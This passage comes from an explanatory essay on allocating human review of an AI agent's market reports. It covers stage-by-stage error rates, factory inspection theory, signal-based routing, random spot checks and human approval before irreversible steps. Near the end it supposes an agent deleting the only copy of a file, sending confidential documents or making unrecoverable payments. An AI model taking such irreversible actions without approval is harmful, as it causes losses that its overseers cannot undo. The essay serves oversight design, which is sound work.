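| Conclusion | 10% | 40% | 10 | 3.1 | 0.31 |

Reviewing the data cuts its error rate from 15% to 3%, which raises the share of correct reports to 78.6%. Reviewing any other stage raises that share less, so a firm with one important report and one hour for review should check the data. A firm with many reports should start with the plans, because an hour spent reviewing twelve plans adds 0.46 correct reports on average, compared with 0.10 for an hour spent on one report's data.

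Leftover time can go to the next-best review. If the firm produces 40 reports a month and has 20 hours for review, it can check every plan and every conclusion in 10 hours, then spend the other 10 checking the data in ten reports. It would then expect 31.4 correct reports, compared with 27.5 without review and 29.5 if it spent all 20 hours checking data.

### When the ranking changes

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

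| Change | Plan gain | Data gain | Conclusion gain | Best in total | Best per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 9.7 | 3.1 | Data | Plan |
| Data review takes 12 minutes | 3.8 | 9.7 | 3.1 | Data | Data |
| Plan review fixes only 10% of flaws | 0.8 | 9.7 | 3.1 | Data | Conclusion |
| Plan review also spoils 5% of sound plans | 0.4 | 9.7 | 3.1 | Data | Conclusion |
| Only 6% of data sets contain a harmful error | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 | Plan | Plan |
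| Errors fall on the same reports | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | Data | Data |

Data review might take 12 minutes if a program compared every copied figure with its source and left only the mismatches to a person. The low success rate for plan review is realistic for reviewers who know little about the task, like the participants in He and colleagues' currency task. Because 90% of the plans are sound, plan review does more harm than good if it spoils more than 5.6% of those sound plans.

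In the last row, 10% of reports are so hard that the agent makes an error at every stage, and another 5% have an error only in the data. Fixing the plan of a hard report still leaves its data and conclusion wrong. A firm that records only each stage's average error rate cannot tell this case from the original one, so it should also record which errors occur together.

### Adding a review of the finished report

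The firm could also have someone review the finished report. Suppose this end review fixes 30% of wrong reports but spoils 5% of correct ones. With no other review, it fixes 9.3 reports in every 100 and spoils 3.4, a net gain of 5.9 points. That is more than the plan or conclusion review adds, but the end review would have to take less than eight minutes to add more accuracy per minute than the plan review.

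Its value falls as the reports improve. After reviews of all three stages, 86.6% of reports are correct. The end review would then repair 4.0 in every 100 and spoil 4.3, so it would slightly lower accuracy. A review that fixes a share r of wrong results and spoils a share s of correct ones helps only if the share of correct results is below

r / (r + s)

which is 85.7% here. If reviewers had to cite a source before changing anything, and this cut the spoiled share to 1%, the end review would help until 97% of reports were correct.

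### Where factories put their inspectors

Manufacturers have a similar problem. A product passes through a series of operations, an inspector can check it after any of them, and every inspection costs money. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) looked for the inspection points, and the share of items to inspect at each one, that would give the lowest total cost of inspection and scrap.

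Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, summarises their result: at each point, it is cheapest to inspect either every item or none. The reason is easiest to see with one inspection point. If an inspection costs k, a share p of items is defective, and each defect that escapes costs L, then inspecting a share f of the items costs, per item,

f × k + (1 − f) × p × L

The average cost per item changes linearly with f, the fraction of items inspected, so it is lowest when inspecting either every item or none. If an inspection costs €2 and 5% of items have a defect that would cost €100 if missed, inspecting everything costs €2 per item, inspecting nothing costs €5, and inspecting half costs €3.50.

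The inspection points still have to be chosen, and 20 operations allow more than a million possible sets of them. In *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969), White turned the choice into a search for the shortest route through a network. Trippi used a similar method. It calculates the cost of every stretch between one inspection and the next, then finds the cheapest chain of stretches from start to finish. Twenty operations require only 231 such calculations. Trippi also found that putting inspectors in slightly the wrong places had fairly little effect on the total cost, which is encouraging for a firm with only rough estimates.

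Trippi also found that when one irreparable fault is enough to reject an item, the inspector should start with the check that has the lowest ratio of time taken to chance of finding a fault. If the bicycle maker discarded every report in which it found a flaw, this ratio would be 100 minutes for the plan, 250 for the conclusion and 500 for the data. Checking in that order would take an average of 69 minutes per report, compared with 73 in the reverse order.

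### Which assumptions fail for AI work

Trippi assumed that inspectors never miss a defect, that defects at different stages are independent, and that their rates are known and constant. The first assumption was common. In *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies*, Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006) classified 32 of 58 papers as assuming perfect inspectors. The papers also commonly assumed that a product is either good or bad and that the customer can always tell which. The bicycle maker, however, may not know whether a market report was right until long after acting on it.

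The best inspection plan can depend on how often inspectors make mistakes. In *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), Eppen and Hurst found that a simple boundary usually, but not always, separates the conditions that call for inspection from those that don't. Ballou and Pazer's *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982) found that inspectors' average error rates could change both the number of inspection points and their best positions, while variation around those averages made little difference. If that also holds for AI work, a firm should first measure the share of errors its reviewers miss at each stage, and worry less about how much that share varies from day to day.

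Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, tried to apply the theory at a Hewlett-Packard plant where inspection made up about half of manufacturing costs. Every board went through separate tests of its individual components, its functions, and the complete product. Under the model, the best selection of tests was different for each of three types of board.

| Board type | Recommended tests | Predicted cut in inspection costs |
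|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components and complete product | 20% |
| 2 | Functions only | 23% |
| 3 | Functions and complete product | 6.5% |

False alarms were one reason to drop the component test. About 55% of the components it rejected were good, and engineers had to investigate a false alarm as thoroughly as a real fault. Before the study, managers had been inclined to rely more on this test and drop the functional one.

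The savings are predictions, and the plant could not isolate the model's effect on its actual costs. The plant only had records of boards that had gone through every test, so it could not tell from them how well a later test would perform if more faults reached it. Chevalier and Wein had to assume that the number of missed faults would rise in proportion to the number reaching the test. A firm that stops reviewing plans has the same problem, because its end reviewers have only seen reports whose plans someone had already checked. The plant used the model for about two years, until its products changed and the model became obsolete. New AI models appear more often than that, so a firm will need to update how it divides review time for an agent's work sooner.

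The all-or-nothing result also depends on knowing the error rates. If a firm doesn't know how often its agent miscopies figures, checking some of the reports reveals the rate, a benefit that the cost formula leaves out. Checking may also reveal why the errors happen. Mandroli and colleagues point out that removing defective products doesn't improve the process that made them. If the agent keeps counting ordinary electric bicycles as cargo bikes, a clearer instruction could prevent the error in every later report.

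### Sending doubtful work to a reviewer

Reviewing everything or nothing makes sense if the items look equally risky beforehand. But AI outputs often come with signals of which ones are doubtful, such as the model's confidence, disagreement between several attempts, or another model's assessment. Routing uses these signals to decide which items a reviewer sees.

Using a signal to choose which reports get a data review could nearly triple the number of correct reports the reviews add. Of the bicycle maker's 40 monthly reports, six would have harmful data errors on average. Ten reports chosen at random would include an average of 1.5 of those six, and reviewing their data would add 1.1 correct reports. If the ten chosen using a signal included 4.5 of the six, the reviews would add 3.2 correct reports for the same 10 hours of work.

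Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tested using a model's verdicts to set the order of review. FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences paired with logical formulas, and the researchers found that about 42% of the formulas they examined in each were wrong. The model, Gemma 4, judged each formula correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement for those it judged incorrect or uncertain. A simulated reviewer then read the uncertain items first, then the incorrect ones, then those judged correct, and corrected every error. The table shows how much of each collection the reviewer had to read before 90% of it was right.

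| Starting formulas and order of review | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas newly written by the model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Original formulas with the judge's replacements, ordered by verdict | 20% | 5% |

Routing accounts for only part of the drop from 76% to 5% for MALLS. The model's own formulas were better than the originals, so having it rewrite everything cut the necessary reading to 29% even without routing. The simulated reviewer also never made a mistake. Real reviewers do, so they would need to read more to reach the same accuracy. When the researchers ran the method on a third collection, which had no errors, the models' replacements introduced errors into up to 5% of it.

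Routing can also decide how thorough a check should be. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, did this for questions about companies' financial reports. After a model answered a question, a small program called a router chose between no check, a light check for obvious slips, and a full check in which the model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer. To train the router, the researchers ran all three options on 6,251 questions with known answers and labelled each question with the option that had the highest value of

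correct (1 or 0) − λ × cost

The router assigns less checking when λ is higher. It uses only information available before the check, such as the wording of the question, the size of the table, and whether the answer lists figures without sources.

For all six models tested, routing gave better accuracy at a given cost than treating every answer alike. The first spending on checks brought large gains, and further spending brought smaller ones. In some cases routing matched or beat the accuracy of fully checking everything, possibly because the full check changed some answers that were already right. The published curves somewhat overstate routing's benefit because they show only the best of about a hundred routers per model, chosen by their results on the test questions. Training the routers also required thousands of questions with known answers, which few firms have for market reports.

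### Scores that mean different things

Most routing rules compare all items on one scale, which works only if a given score means the same thing for every kind of item. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) found that it often doesn't. The study measured how uncertain small models were about each word of their answers, divided that score by the resources needed to check the answer, and checked the answers with the highest results.

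Among short programs written by one model, Qwen3-8B, 71% of the quarter that took the most work to check were wrong, yet the rule checked only 15% of that quarter. It checked 31% of the quarter that took the least work, where 42% were wrong. Among the programs that took the most work, the uncertainty score was only weakly related to whether a program was wrong. Market reports on countries with poor statistics could have the same problem, because they would take longest to check and probably contain the most errors.

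Yang then gave each group its own cut-off, so that items that take long to check no longer competed with quick ones. This raised the share of checks that found an error by up to 17 percentage points on programs, but lowered it by up to 20 points on mathematics problems. A rule that first compared both methods on a trial set kept most of the gain on programs and avoided most of the loss in mathematics. These results count errors found per check, and some checks take much longer than others, so the results don't show which method finds the most errors per hour.

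In the peer-review study by Tan and colleagues, routing by disagreement did worse than the rule that combined a judgement's relevance with its unpredictability. With three judgements per paper, the combined rule always chose originality, significance and the evidence for the claims. Rules that adapted the choice to each paper did slightly worse. For similar reports produced on a regular schedule, a fixed checklist may work as well as routing and is much easier to run.

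### Why some checks should be random

Even a good signal misses some errors. In Brunello and colleagues' study, the judge accepted about half of the formulas, and more than 97% of these were right. A reviewer who read only the other half would miss the few wrong formulas the judge had accepted. The researchers knew about these errors because people had checked every formula. A firm that reviews only flagged work learns how many of its flags are false alarms but not how many errors pass without a flag.

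Some of those errors could be systematic. If every attempt at the market report leaves out leasing schemes, nothing flags the report and nobody reviews it. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged reports helps by measuring how many errors the signal misses. The sample can also be used to correct estimates, as with the advertisements for cargo bikes.

If a reviewer checks n random unflagged items and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate among them is below roughly

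3 / n

A hundred clean checks therefore put the limit on the error rate at 3% if the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 39% of errors, as Park and colleagues' participants did with omissions, the limit is nearly 8%. A small firm will learn its error rate slowly. If the bicycle maker replaces one of its ten routed data reviews with a random one each month, it gives up about 0.3 correct reports a month. After a year, even if all twelve random checks are clean, the error rate among unflagged reports could still be above 20%.

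The need for random checks declines as evidence accumulates. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) divide one budget of checks among many answers that must each meet several criteria. Their method assigns most checks using its current estimates, but it also sets a minimum number for every combination of answer and criterion, so that an unlucky early score cannot rule out a good answer. These minimums add up to about 10 of the first 100 checks and 100 of the first 10,000. The method assumes that the underlying quality stays the same, so a firm that switches to a new model should go back to a higher share of random checks.

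Tan and colleagues recommend fully reviewing a random sample for the same reason, and suggest that humans should always review some factors. Their rule never chose ethics, because so few of the reviews discussed it (1.6–3.8%) that it could explain little of the variation in scores. Requiring it added one human judgement per paper and hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions.

### Actions that nobody can undo

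The calculations so far assume that someone can still fix an error after finding it. A reviewer who checks the work late can't fix the error if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file, sent a confidential document or made a payment that the recipient won't return. In those cases, F is zero in the formula for marginal accuracy, however good the reviewer is at detecting the error.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of what such a check is worth. Suppose the bicycle maker lets the agent place stock orders that each require a non-refundable €40,000 deposit, and 2% of the orders are wrong. A ten-minute review before payment that catches 60% of the wrong orders raises accuracy by only 1.2 points, less per minute than any review in the first table. But it saves an average of €480 per order, far more than the reviewer's time costs, whereas the same review after payment would save nothing.

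The check should come just before the irreversible step, even if that is late in the work, because the reviewer then has the most evidence and can still prevent the loss. Trippi gives the example of an assembly that an inspector can test easily before a worker adds the outer casing but cannot test afterwards. If the agent's last action is to publish the market report, the check should come at the end of the run, just before publication.

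Firms can also make some of these actions reversible. In another of Trippi's examples, a worker can often rework a part after removing too little material but may have to scrap it after removing too much. An agent could move files to an archive instead of deleting them, or prepare an order for someone else to send. If an action can't be made reversible, a person should approve it even when the agent is confident, because a routing score estimates how likely an error is without measuring how much harm it would do.
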